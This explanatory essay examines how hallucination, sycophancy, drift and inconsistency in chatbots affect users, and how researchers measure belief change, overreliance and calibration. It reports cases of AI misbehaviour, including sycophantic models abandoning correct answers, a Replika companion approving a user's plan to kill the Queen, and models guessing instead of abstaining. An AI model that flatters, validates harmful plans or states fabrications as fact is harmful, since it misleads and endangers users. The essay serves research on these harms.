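# How hallucination, sycophancy, drift and inconsistency in language models affect the people who use them

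## What goes wrong in a model's answers, and when that harms a user

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what is likely to come next, based on a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let people converse with such a model. People ask them for medical advice, legal research, homework help, company, and opinions on whether to leave a partner. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reports that 900 million people use it each week, a figure cited in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026).

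A model's answers go wrong in four main ways. They can state falsehoods as fact (hallucination), agree or flatter without good reason (sycophancy), or contradict other answers to the same question (inconsistency). The model's behaviour can also change over a long conversation (drift). Researchers can measure all four from the text alone, but the text doesn't show whether a user was harmed, because a false statement does no harm if nobody believes it and even a true one can encourage someone to go ahead with a bad plan.

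### How a chatbot produces an answer

A model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. From everything in the conversation so far it computes a probability for each possible next token. The software draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

P(answer) = P(token 1 | conversation) × P(token 2 | conversation, token 1) × P(token 3 | conversation, tokens 1 and 2) × …

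Applications seldom take the most probable token every time, because sampling gives more varied text, according to an article in ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers. As a result, one question can have several answers. The article gives the example of a fact that a model recalls with 99 per cent probability. If a million people asked for that fact, about 10,000 of them would get something else. A model may also produce the fact for 99 per cent of the reasonable ways of asking and fail on the rest, and the person asking cannot tell which kind of phrasing they have used.

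Each term in the product depends on the text before it, including the model's own earlier words. If a model begins its reply to "Is the sky blue?" with "No", an elaborate false explanation may come next, because a reason usually follows a "No" (this example is also from ACM Queue). The earlier text also includes whatever the user has typed, such as opinions, hopes, and irritation at the last answer.

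A model trained only to predict text makes a poor assistant, so companies add a second stage of training, usually reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers that the second model scores highly. This rewards answers that raters approve of, which are not always true, because raters cannot check everything and have their own tastes.

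### Hallucination, and how often it happens

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents fluently as fact. For example, a model might claim that insulin treats severe hypoglycaemia (low blood sugar), which is dangerous because insulin lowers blood sugar further. The ACM Queue article also contains a real hallucination, in a reference that came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The authors left it in, with a note that no paper by the cited author supports the statement.

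*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) distinguishes output that contradicts the text a user supplied from output that contradicts facts about the world. If a model summarizes an article about the American drug regulator's 2019 approval of an Ebola vaccine and writes that the regulator rejected it, the user can catch the error by checking the article. If the model invents a vaccine when answering a question that came with no text, the user has no source at hand to check.

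Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models produce falsehoods instead of declining to answer because training and testing reward guesses. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average. A blank scores zero, so guessing never lowers the score. If a wrong answer loses a point, the guess averages *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points, which is better than a blank only when *p* is above one half. Kalai and colleagues want the dominant existing tests rescored along these lines. Human raters add to the pressure to guess. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), they often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so they can rate a plausible fabrication above an admission of ignorance.

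Cossio sets out a proof that hallucination is inevitable. For any computable model, one can construct a set of correct answers that differs from the model's output at least once at every stage of its training, by picking a question at each stage and declaring some answer other than the model's to be correct. The proof is sound, but it defines hallucination as any output except the one correct string, which includes "I don't know". It therefore rules out a model that is right about everything, but not one that declines to answer when unsure, and it gives no rate of hallucination for ordinary questions. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) contrasts the proof with some evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false items.

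*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics. Models get +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer, which gives an index from −100 to 100. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest index, 44, on the results page of Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test. Claude Fable 5.1 had an index of 43 and the highest share of right answers, 67 per cent. Since the index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, Fable 5.1 must have answered about 24 per cent of the questions wrongly and declined about 9 per cent.

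The same company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis (2025) defines as wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus refusals. Fable 5.1's rate is roughly 73 per cent, so when the model did not have the right answer, it gave a wrong one about three times in four. The rate does not measure the share of all its answers that were false.

GPT-5.5's hallucination rate depends heavily on how it is measured. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis's page listed it with 57 per cent of questions right and an index of 20, which implies that it answered about 37 per cent of all questions wrongly, or 86 per cent of those it did not get right. On Vectara's test, which checks summaries against the documents they summarise, its rate was 9.3 per cent, though that figure comes second-hand from the blog CodingFleet and the settings may differ. None of these hallucination rates is the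 share of ordinary chats in which a user meets a falsehood.

### Sycophancy, and the dispute over what it is

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm the user's views, actions or self-image when this is unwarranted. For example, a user rejects a correct answer without offering an argument, and the model apologises and adopts the user's error. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) points out that models, unlike human flatterers, don't flatter because they want something. Their flattery comes from training data and from objectives that favour agreement. Raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their approval rewards agreement along with accuracy.

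Du and colleagues also distinguish sycophancy from hallucination, in which the information itself is wrong. A sycophantic answer may be accurate in every sentence and still go wrong, for instance by listing only the facts that favour the user's side.

Beyond this, researchers do not agree on what "sycophancy" covers. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy*, read 70 papers and sorted the behaviours in them by whether the model responds to the user's position or to the user as a person, and whether it does so openly or through tone, framing and omission. The table shows how many papers cover each kind of behaviour; a paper can count more than once.

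| | Position: checkable claims | Position: opinions and values | Person: abilities and character | Person: feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 44 | 30 | 12 | 11 |
| Implicit | 11 | 16 | 1 | 5 |

The most studied case by far is a model that abandons a correct answer. Only one of the 70 papers looked at a model that lowers its standards for a user without openly praising them, which is probably the failure the user is least likely to notice.

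Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic of the models tested on SycEval, a benchmark (a standard test for models) that counts how often models give way to factual rebuttals. It ranked as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which looks for validation and unchallenged assumptions in personal advice. Ye and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the two benchmarks measure different things. That seems right, because a company can train a model to hold firm on arithmetic without changing how it responds to an unhappy spouse.

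They then asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). About 94 per cent agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they disagreed about what it is. The average ranking of the behaviours was very stable (a reliability of 0.96, where 1 is perfect), but the reliability of any single expert's rating was only 0.18. The researchers recognised sycophancy towards a person's position whether it was open (a mean rating of 1.13) or implicit (1.20). They recognised sycophancy towards the person only when it was open (1.15, against 0.14 for the implicit forms). The respondents were mostly academics, and 47 of them had written papers in the review, so they should, if anything, have agreed more than most groups would. They also judged one-line descriptions, whereas real users meet whole conversations.

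Other papers define sycophancy differently. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) requires all three of the following: a cue from the user that invites agreement, a response that moves towards the cue, and a loss of "epistemic integrity", meaning roughly that agreement displaces independent judgement. Under this definition, warmth alone is not sycophancy, and a response can be sycophantic without containing a factual error. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) use a simpler definition for their experiments, counting any active affirmation of the user's views and reasoning. This is easy to produce in a laboratory, but it includes agreement with users who are right. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, complain that researchers have not studied people's perceptions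 of sycophancy at all.

A California bill, SB 1119, instead defines sycophancy by its likely effect on the user. It calls a chatbot excessively sycophantic if its behaviour is likely to "subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision making, or choice". This may suit a law, although Ye and colleagues note that a company would still need to know which behaviours cause the impairment. It does not suit a study of effects, because it assumes that sycophancy impairs people. Defining sycophancy by the model's output allows researchers to test whether it does.

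### Inconsistency, drift and modulation

A model is inconsistent when it gives different or contradictory answers to the same or an equivalent question, within one response or across several. In an example from ACM Queue, a model advises amoxicillin as a safe alternative for patients with a penicillin allergy, then in the next sentence warns against amoxicillin for anyone with an antibiotic allergy. The first sentence is the dangerous one, because amoxicillin is a penicillin. Random sampling and sensitivity to wording are enough to cause inconsistency across conversations, and pressure from the user adds to it within a conversation.

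Drift is a gradual change in a model's behaviour as a conversation lengthens. Suppose a user presents a theory of physics. In its third reply, the model points out that the equations do not balance. In its twentieth, it calls the problem minor, and by its sixtieth it is discussing which journal to send the theory to. No single reply reverses the one before. The change happens because each reply depends on the earlier text, and after sixty exchanges most of that text is enthusiastic. Du and colleagues use the term "stance drift" for cases where a model first disagrees and then concedes under pressure. Researchers have measured such changes over long conversations with scripted users.

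Anthropic, which makes Claude, found sycophancy in 9 per cent of about 38,000 real conversations in which people asked for personal guidance. Ye and colleagues report that the rate was 18 per cent when users pushed back and 9 per cent when they did not. Pushback may cause some of that difference, but people may also push back more on subjects where a model already tends to flatter. Relationships, where the rate was 25 per cent, look like one such subject.

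A model update, by contrast, is a change that the company makes to the model. It can alter the model's behaviour overnight for all users. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released a version of its model GPT-4o that it soon withdrew for being overly flattering.

Here, "modulation" means a shift in a model's tone, warmth, stance or persona (the stable character it presents, such as a helpful assistant). The term is not established in this field. Du and colleagues, for example, use it only for the human voice. Modulation is unpredictable when the user neither asked for it nor could foresee it. A user has reason to be surprised when an affectionate companion turns formal in the middle of a conversation, but not when a tutor is stern at the user's request.

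### Unpredictable answers and harmful ones

Unpredictability is variation in output that the user cannot foresee. Harm is a bad change in the user, such as a false belief, a worse decision, a broken friendship or lost sleep. A destabilising effect is a harm that weakens a person's grasp of fact, judgement, relationships or emotional balance. The 185 accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed describe harm in this sense, including isolation, lost jobs and admissions to hospital. However, people volunteered these accounts, and such reports cannot establish that a chatbot was the cause. Experimenters more often record a belief shift, the change in a person's rated conviction from before a conversation to after it, which may be towards the truth.

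A chatbot can behave predictably and still harm users, for example by praising every plan they propose. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) write that unearned affirmation can give people a sense of licence regardless of merit, strengthen bad habits of thought, and let them act on a one-sided reading of a quarrel. Expecting flattery does not necessarily protect users from its effects. Du and colleagues cite studies in which flattery from a computer improved people's mood and their opinion of the computer even when they recognised it as insincere.

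If someone asks a model twice how long to boil an egg, the two answers will probably differ in length, order and tone. Nobody could have predicted the exact wording, but the differences do no harm as long as both answers give the same cooking time.

Now let two people describe the same sudden headache in slightly different words. One answer sends the first of them to hospital, and the other tells the second to lie down in a dark room. This variation is unforeseeable and it can kill. It is also invisible, because each of them sees one answer, and that answer reads perfectly well. (Medical advice is one of the subjects on which researchers have run a trial with real users.)

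If one person sees both answers, though, the effect may reverse. A patient who reads the two sentences about amoxicillin together can see, without medical knowledge, that something is wrong, and can ring a pharmacist. If the model had produced only the first sentence, it would have been more consistent but more dangerous. The contradiction protects only readers who notice it and can check elsewhere, which is a lot to ask of someone who is frightened or forty minutes into a conversation.

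### From an error to a harm

For a false statement to harm a user, the model must make it, the user must see it, fail to detect the error, believe it and act on it, and the action must do harm. The rate of harm is the product of the probabilities of these steps, each given that the earlier ones have happened. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Step | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
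| The answer contains an error | 10% | 5% |
| The user reads the part with the error | 60% | 60% |
| The user fails to detect it | 70% | 90% |
| The user believes it | 60% | 90% |
| The user acts on it | 25% | 50% |
| The act has a cost | 20% | 20% |
| Harms per 100,000 answers | 126 | 243 |

Chatbot A makes 10,000 errors in 100,000 answers and harms 126 people. Chatbot B makes half as many errors but harms nearly twice as many people because its users have stopped checking its answers. Real chatbots may not follow this pattern, but an error rate measures only how often a chatbot is wrong. A company that lowers its chatbot's error rate may still increase the harm if users come to trust the product more than the improvement justifies.

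Two terms apply to the middle rows. Overreliance is accepting a model's answer when it is wrong. Calibration is how closely a person's trust in an answer matches how often such answers are right. Researchers also use the word for a model's own confidence, as in the evidence on multiple-choice items above. Careful people can also miss errors. ACM Queue warns that hallucinations can escape even experts, and that reviewers tire when they have a lot to read.

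The sum leaves out how bad each harm is, so a wasted afternoon counts the same as a missed heart attack. It also suits hallucination better than the other behaviours. A sycophantic answer may contain no error for the user to detect, and drift does its damage over many answers rather than in any single one. In the worst cases, the user held the false belief from the start, so the first step in the chain is missing.

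### Hallucinating with a chatbot

The philosopher Lucy Osler offers an account of those cases in *Hallucinating with AI* (2025; published in *Philosophy & Technology* in 2026). She grants that systems hallucinate *at* us by producing falsehoods that we may accept, but she is interested in how a user comes to hallucinate *with* one. She uses "hallucinate" loosely, for beliefs, memories and stories about oneself that have become detached from reality, and allows that "delusion" would also work.

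Osler's argument rests on distributed cognition, the theory that thinking can extend over a person and the tools they use. The standard example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps addresses in a notebook. He looks up the way to a museum where other people would remember it, and some philosophers count the notebook as part of his memory. For Osler, a tool belongs more fully to someone's thinking the more they trust it, the more often and automatically they turn to it, and the more closely it fits them. A chatbot that stores past conversations meets all of these criteria well.

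Osler then replaces Otto's notebook with a chatbot. He asks it for his favourite places in New York, and the list includes a "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art", which does not exist. Perhaps the chatbot adds a generated picture of him standing in it. Otto remembers the museum and goes looking for it, with no sense of having learned something false. On Osler's view, the distortion is in the remembering itself, which takes place across both Otto and the chatbot.

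Her second case is real, and the error began with the user. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He believed he was a Sith assassin, a figure from *Star Wars*. In the weeks before, he had told this to "Sarai", his companion on the chatbot app Replika, and had explained his plan. The chatbot replied that the plan was wise and that he was well trained. When he asked whether Sarai still loved him knowing that he was an assassin, it answered, "Absolutely I do". In Osler's view, the chatbot was both a tool for storing and developing the plan, as a journal might have been, and something like another person. We often settle what is real by checking with others, and the chatbot always confirmed what Chail believed.

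This describes a loop that the chain of errors leaves out, in which the user supplies the belief, the model returns it with approval and added detail, and the user becomes more certain. Writers on the subject call the result a delusional spiral, meaning growing confidence in a false and often outlandish belief over an extended exchange with a chatbot. The loop can exist even if Chail's delusion was not literally spread over him and an app. "The chatbot encouraged him" fits the same facts, and experiments and chat records can test that claim. His case cannot settle whether the encouragement made the difference. Assessors found him psychotic, with delusions and auditory hallucinations, and nobody knows what he would have done if he had confided in a paper journal instead.

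## How effects on beliefs and decisions are measured

To tell whether a chatbot changed someone's mind, a researcher would need to know what that person would have thought without it. Nobody can observe that for a single person such as Chail, but an experiment can estimate it for a group.

In the standard design, participants answer a question or rate a claim and say how confident they are. The researchers randomly assign them to different versions of an assistant, or to no assistant, and then ask again. Because of the random assignment, the groups should be alike on average in knowledge, stubbornness and everything else. If one group's answers change more than another's, and chance doesn't explain the gap, the version caused it. Psychologists used this design to study human advice long before chatbots existed. They call it the judge-advisor framework, because a "judge" receives advice from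 an "advisor" and decides what to do with it.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes a study in which people rated conspiracy theories from 0 to 100 before and after a chat with GPT-4. Their belief fell by 20 per cent. Ratings also change when people are simply asked again, so to measure the chat's effect, researchers have to subtract the change among people who did not have the chat. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), people who received messages from a chatbot moved by −0.35 on average, where a negative number means towards the truth. The control group moved by −0.1, so the chatbot's effect was about −0.25. Without a control group, the effect would have looked 40 per cent larger.

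### What the control group decides

A finding that a flattering chatbot made people more certain always means more certain than some other group, and researchers choose different ones.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment with three groups. One group went straight to a final decision without AI. The other two first talked with a chatbot for two and a half to four minutes, with the chance of a bonus for staying engaged and on topic. Their chatbots differed only in the system prompt, the hidden instructions a model receives before a conversation. One prompt told the chatbot to help participants feel confident in the way they were leaning. Comparing the two chat groups therefore isolates the effect of the added flattery. Comparing a chat group with the no-AI group measures the combined effect of the chatbot and a few minutes of extra thought about the problem.

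An ordinary chatbot already tends to flatter, so it makes a poor neutral control. In the experiments in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, the model wrote a reply without any instruction about its stance, then a second call to the model removed any remaining validating language. Nobody outside the laboratory uses a chatbot like this, so the difference between the flattering and neutral versions is probably larger than the difference a user would notice between a flattering product and a normal one.

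The same researchers also built a version that challenges users, by inserting a hidden exchange in which a user asks the model to point out flaws in reasoning. Using such a version as the control can make flattery's effect look larger than it is. If flattery raises confidence by 2 points and criticism lowers it by 10, the groups differ by 12 points, but flattery caused only 2 of them. The experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reduces this ambiguity by including a group that uses an unmodified GPT model, alongside groups that receive either a flattering version or feedback that contradicts their guesses.

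A human adviser is the right control for testing whether people treat advice from a machine differently, although human advisers also type more slowly and write less than a model does. A static hint, such as a line stating that the answer is A, gives the recommendation without the conversation. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used both in their experiments on repeated advice, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

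### The measures, with one example

Venus has a hotter surface than Mercury. In a hypothetical example, Anna reads this claim and gives it a 70 per cent chance of being true. An assistant wrongly tells her that Mercury must be hotter because it is nearer the Sun, and gives the claim a 20 per cent chance. Anna then lowers her own estimate to 40 per cent.

Subtracting 50 from each of her ratings turns them into +20 and −10, so that the sign shows which side she is on. Call the first rating *x*₁ and the second *x*₂, and let *a* be +1 if the assistant supports the claim and −1 if it opposes it. Then:

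belief switch = 1 if *x*₁ × *x*₂ < 0, and otherwise 0

belief shift = *a* × (*x*₂ − *x*₁)

Anna has switched sides, and her belief shift is −1 × (−10 − 20) = 30 points towards the assistant. If she had only come down to 55, she would not have switched sides, but her belief would still have shifted 15 points, which her yes-or-no answers would not show. Belief shift has a ceiling, because someone who already agrees with the assistant and is certain cannot move any further towards it.

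Weight of advice expresses the same movement as a share of the distance to the adviser's figure:

weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)

For Anna this is (40 − 70) ÷ (20 − 70) = 0.6. A value of 0 would mean she ignored the assistant, and 1 would mean she adopted its figure. The formula is undefined if the advice equals her first estimate, and it can give extreme values if the two are close. The forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) instead fitted one weight to the pooled forecasts of everyone who received the same kind of advice. A quarter of the points in each round were for the first forecast, so participants had a reason to try before the advice arrived. Both methods require the advice to be a number, so they can't be used for most of what people ask chatbots about their lives.

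None of these measures depends on whether the assistant was right. Two others do:

overreliance = wrong answers accepted ÷ wrong answers shown

underreliance = right answers rejected ÷ right answers shown

Suppose Anna sees ten answers from an assistant, seven right and three wrong. She accepts six of the right ones and two of the wrong ones. Her overreliance, the share of wrong answers she accepts, is 2 ÷ 3, or 67 per cent. Her underreliance, the share of right answers she rejects, is 1 ÷ 7, or 14 per cent. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out that counting agreement includes answers people would have given anyway. If Anna had already made one of the two mistakes before she saw the advice, the assistant changed her answer for the worse only once. Many researchers therefore use the switch fraction, which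 measures how often people switch from their own first answer to the assistant's.

Anna also estimates how likely each of the ten answers is to be right. She says 95 per cent for six of them, of which four are right, and 70 per cent for the other four, of which three are right. On average she expects 85 per cent and gets 70. The usual summary, expected calibration error, sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence:

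calibration error = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |average confidence − share right|

Anna's calibration error is 0.6 × |0.95 − 0.67| + 0.4 × |0.70 − 0.75|, or about 0.19. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) calculated this error for people and for the model's internal probabilities, and called the difference the calibration gap. If the model's error were 0.05, Anna's gap would be about 0.14.

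The 301 participants, who judged answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, had a much larger error than the models did, mainly because they trusted the answers too much on the multiple-choice questions. The size of that effect depends partly on the questions, which the researchers chose to cover every level of model confidence. As a result, the models were right only 50 to 63 per cent of the time, and anyone who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have looked overconfident.

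Good calibration alone doesn't protect users, because they may know that a quarter of the answers are wrong without knowing which ones. Steyvers and colleagues call the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones discrimination. They measure it by the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. Anna scores 0.45, counting ties as half. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6, while the models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

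Even the models' scores are less impressive than they sound. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a model that scores 0.71 and withholds its doubtful answers. To cut its error rate from 25 to 5 per cent, the model must discard 52 per cent of its correct answers. A user with a score of 0.6 would presumably have to discard more.

The last step goes from Anna to a group. Suppose 100 people hear the false argument about Mercury and shift by 12 points on average, while 100 people with no assistant drift 4 points in the same direction. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary, is 20 in both groups. Cohen's *d* is the difference in means divided by that spread:

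*d* = (12 − 4) ÷ 20 = 0.4

By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the changes follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.4 means that a random person from the first group has shifted more than a random person from the second about 61 per cent of the time. Dividing by the spread lets researchers compare studies that used different scales, but the resulting number doesn't show what the scale measured. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated a chatbot designed to be sycophantic as more sycophantic than one designed not to be, with a *d* of 2.32. This is a very large effect on what people thought of the chatbot, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot changed what they thought about anything else.

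### Detail, confidence and changed beliefs

The formulas for belief switch and belief shift come from an online experiment with 304 American adults. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. Each participant judged 24 items from a pool of 120 factual claims, based on questions people had typed into a search engine, and 120 opinions from a Reddit debating forum. They rated each item on a slider from 0 to 100 that excluded the midpoint, read a prewritten AI answer, said which side the answer took, and then rated the item again with their first rating still marked on the slider.

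The answers varied in how detailed they were and how confident they sounded. Sparse answers had one citation, one key fact and at most one statistic, while detailed answers had at least two of each. Low-confidence answers contained hedges such as "I'm not sure", high-confidence answers contained phrases such as "Undoubtedly", and medium-confidence answers contained neither.

Medium-confidence answers moved beliefs most, by an average of 15.6 points towards the AI's side, compared with 13.2 for high confidence and 10.6 for low. More detail added about 3.7 points. Detail more than doubled the odds that a participant switched sides, as did medium confidence compared with low, but high confidence did not detectably increase switching. The researchers found no significant interaction between detail and confidence, so detailed, medium-confidence answers had the largest effect because the two effects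 added up. Participants moved more on facts (15.4 points) than on opinions (10.9), and more when their first rating was weak.

The label "medium confidence" is slightly misleading for the most persuasive tone, which was a plain statement. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people hear plain statements as confident, so the experiment does not show that a modest chatbot persuades best. It suggests that adding "Undoubtedly" to a plain statement makes it no more persuasive and may make it less so. This is tentative because the regressions compared each of these two tones with hedging, not with each other.

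An average shift also conceals very different reactions:

| Response to the AI's answer | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Changed sides to agree with it | 21.0% |
| Already agreed, and became surer | 28.7% |
| Still disagreed, but less strongly | 9.0% |
| Did not move | 22.1% |
| Moved away from the AI's side | 19.3% |

Some of the apparent defiance in the last row was confusion about which side the AI had taken, which participants misread in nearly 10 per cent of cases. When the researchers used the side participants thought the AI had taken, the figure in that row fell to 12.2 per cent.

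In the factual task the AI was always right, but participants did not know this. Their agreement with it, and therefore their accuracy, rose from 63.3 to 80.0 per cent. The same deference would have been overreliance if the answers had been false. No group rated the claims twice without reading an answer, so the comparison between tones is more reliable than any single average. The researchers also removed ten people who scored below 50 per cent on the facts. Because the AI was always right, these may have included some of the people who resisted it most.

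### Perceived reliability

Outside such experiments there is often no answer key, and it is tempting to ask users how reliable a chatbot seemed. The scale that *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* introduces is a questionnaire for this purpose. It has ten statements in five pairs, which cover factual accuracy, sources, logic, deceptive presentation, and whether the user could steer the model towards better answers. Each pair has one favourable and one unfavourable statement, and users rate both from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The score for a pair is:

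(favourable rating − unfavourable rating) ÷ 4

The overall score is the average of the five scores and runs from −1 to +1. Someone who agrees that a response was factually reliable (+1) and strongly disagrees that the model often fabricated things (−2) gives an accuracy score of 0.75.

Trained students administered the scale to 193 people, each of whom tried two of five commercial chatbots. Participants asked questions whose answers they could check, and trick questions, such as one about the career of a chemist who does not exist. The mean score was 0.34 for factual accuracy but only 0.09 for deceptive presentation. In 44 per cent of the ratings, participants agreed that the chatbot had presented falsehoods confidently and misleadingly, and in 23 per cent they agreed that it had produced them frequently.

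The ratings are internally consistent (a reliability of 0.87), but that only means that people who rated one item highly tended to rate the others highly too. Suppose a chatbot gives a pharmacist and a patient the same wrong dose. The pharmacist notices the error and gives a low rating, while the patient, who is the one in danger, misses it and gives full marks. A company could even raise its score by making errors harder to notice.

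Müller and colleagues, who developed the scale, acknowledge that they have not compared its scores with any objective measure of hallucination. They write that the scale should be renamed or rebuilt if its correlation with factual precision turns out to be below 0.20. The low score for deceptive presentation may also be partly due to the wording. One of its two statements is that false information was easy to recognise, and it is unclear how a user who saw no false information should respond.

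### From the laboratory to ordinary use

Researchers usually instruct the model to give wrong answers or flatter the user, because waiting for it to do so unprompted would take too many participants. These experiments estimate how such behavior affects people, but not how often it occurs. Instructed errors may also differ from natural ones. A model told to defend a false answer argues for it at length, whereas a real hallucination can be one bad reference in an otherwise sound reply.

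Most trials are short. The median participant in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* finished in 5.4 minutes. A few trials have lasted longer, including a three-week trial of agreeable chatbots and a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, but none comes close to years of daily use. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) argue in *The User-In-Context Framework* that both the user and the chatbot change over time. A chatbot with memory adapts to the person, and the company may update it without notice, so the chatbot in a user's 500th conversation differs from the one in their tenth.

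Participants may also leave an experiment before it ends. In the 5.4-minute experiment, 45 of the 557 recruits gave no final confidence rating, and the analysis of confidence omits them. If a chatbot that contradicts people causes more of them to quit than one that flatters them, the remaining groups are no longer comparable.

Most participants have no stake in factual questions such as whether Venus is hotter than Mercury. For *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues instead recruited people who had been through a real quarrel and had them discuss it with a chatbot over eight rounds. Nobody can look up who was right in such a quarrel, so the researchers cannot calculate overreliance. In fairness to participants, they must also reveal afterwards that they assigned the chatbot's stance, which makes any later check on whether the effect would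 have lasted unreliable.

Those participants reported their views and intentions on rating scales, which can't show whether people who intended to apologise did so. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is something people do. A person's trust may not match their reliance. In the experiment on detail and tone, people said that emphatic answers had influenced them almost as much as plain ones (61.9 against 63.1 out of 100), yet only the plain ones clearly increased switching. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend recording what people do, such as whether they open the sources or how much of the model's text they keep in their final draft.

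Models also go out of date faster than research on them is published. The experiments in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* ran from January to April 2026 on a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. Findings about how often a model writes a given kind of text go out of date with the model, though findings about how people respond to that text should last longer.

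Severe harms are too rare for any of these trials to detect. Suppose that a chatbot sets off a psychotic episode in one user in 10,000 (an invented rate). A trial with 1,000 participants would have less than a 10 per cent chance of including a single case, and raising that chance to 95 per cent would take about 30,000 participants. If a trial of 500 people finds no cases, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6 per cent, which would be 5.4 million people among 900 million weekly users.

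### What other kinds of study can show

Researchers therefore use other methods for the questions that experiments cannot reach, and each has its own blind spot.

| Kind of study | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical model | That a mechanism could produce a delusional spiral, given certain assumptions | Whether real people fit the assumptions |
| Randomised experiment | That one version of an assistant changes people more than another | How common the effect is in ordinary use; rare or slow harms |
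| Test with scripted users | How a model behaves over a long conversation | What the conversation would do to a person |
| Chat logs | What users and models wrote, and in what order | What the user did afterwards, or would have done without the chatbot |
| Case reports | What a severe harm looked like | How common it is, or whether the chatbot caused it |
| Surveys of clinicians | Whether clinicians meet such cases | The rate among users who never seek treatment |
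| Users' reactions to a changed model | How people describe a change that they did not choose | How users who posted nothing reacted |

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* that simulated users can't yet stand in for real ones. They gave six models the demographic and personality data of 391 British participants who had read Reddit comments and updated their opinions. When the models generated their own starting opinions, all six failed to reproduce the updates. The simulated people were neutral too often, and they changed their minds more often than the real participants but by smaller amounts. Such a simulation could miss the few people who change a great deal, who matter most in research on delusional spirals.

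Case reports describe extreme cases, and nobody knows how many ordinary ones there are for each one reported. Ibrahim and colleagues searched 1,339 incidents in a public database of AI failures and found that reports involving overreliance had risen as AI spread. The rise could reflect more harm per user, more users, or more people who know where to report. They concede that the known harms from language models are often isolated cases, and attribute this partly to the lack of good ways to measure overreliance. That may be right, but a lack of good measurement is not evidence that the harms are more common.

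## Mathematical models of a user and an agreeable chatbot

Researchers cannot ethically set off a delusional spiral in a volunteer, so some have simulated one. They write rules for an imaginary user and chatbot, let the two exchange messages, and count how often the user ends up certain of something false. In several of these models the user is a Bayesian, meaning she revises her beliefs in response to evidence exactly according to the rules of probability.

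### Updating a belief

Bayesian updating is easiest to follow in odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 50 per cent is odds of 1, and 75 per cent is odds of 3. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence, if the claim is false)

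Suppose Maya gives even odds that a supplement prevents her migraines. She asks a chatbot, and it describes five trials in which the supplement helped. Each result is 1.5 times as likely if the supplement works as if it doesn't. Her odds become 1 × 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, which is a probability of 7.6 ÷ 8.6, or 88 per cent.

Her arithmetic is right, and every trial may be real. But suppose the chatbot left out five equally strong trials that found no effect, because she sounded hopeful. All ten together would have left her at 50 per cent. Multiplying by 1.5 is correct only if the chatbot would have reported bad results as readily as good ones. If it would have found her five good results whether or not the supplement works, their likelihood ratio is 1 and she should still be at 50 per cent.

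### The simulated conversation

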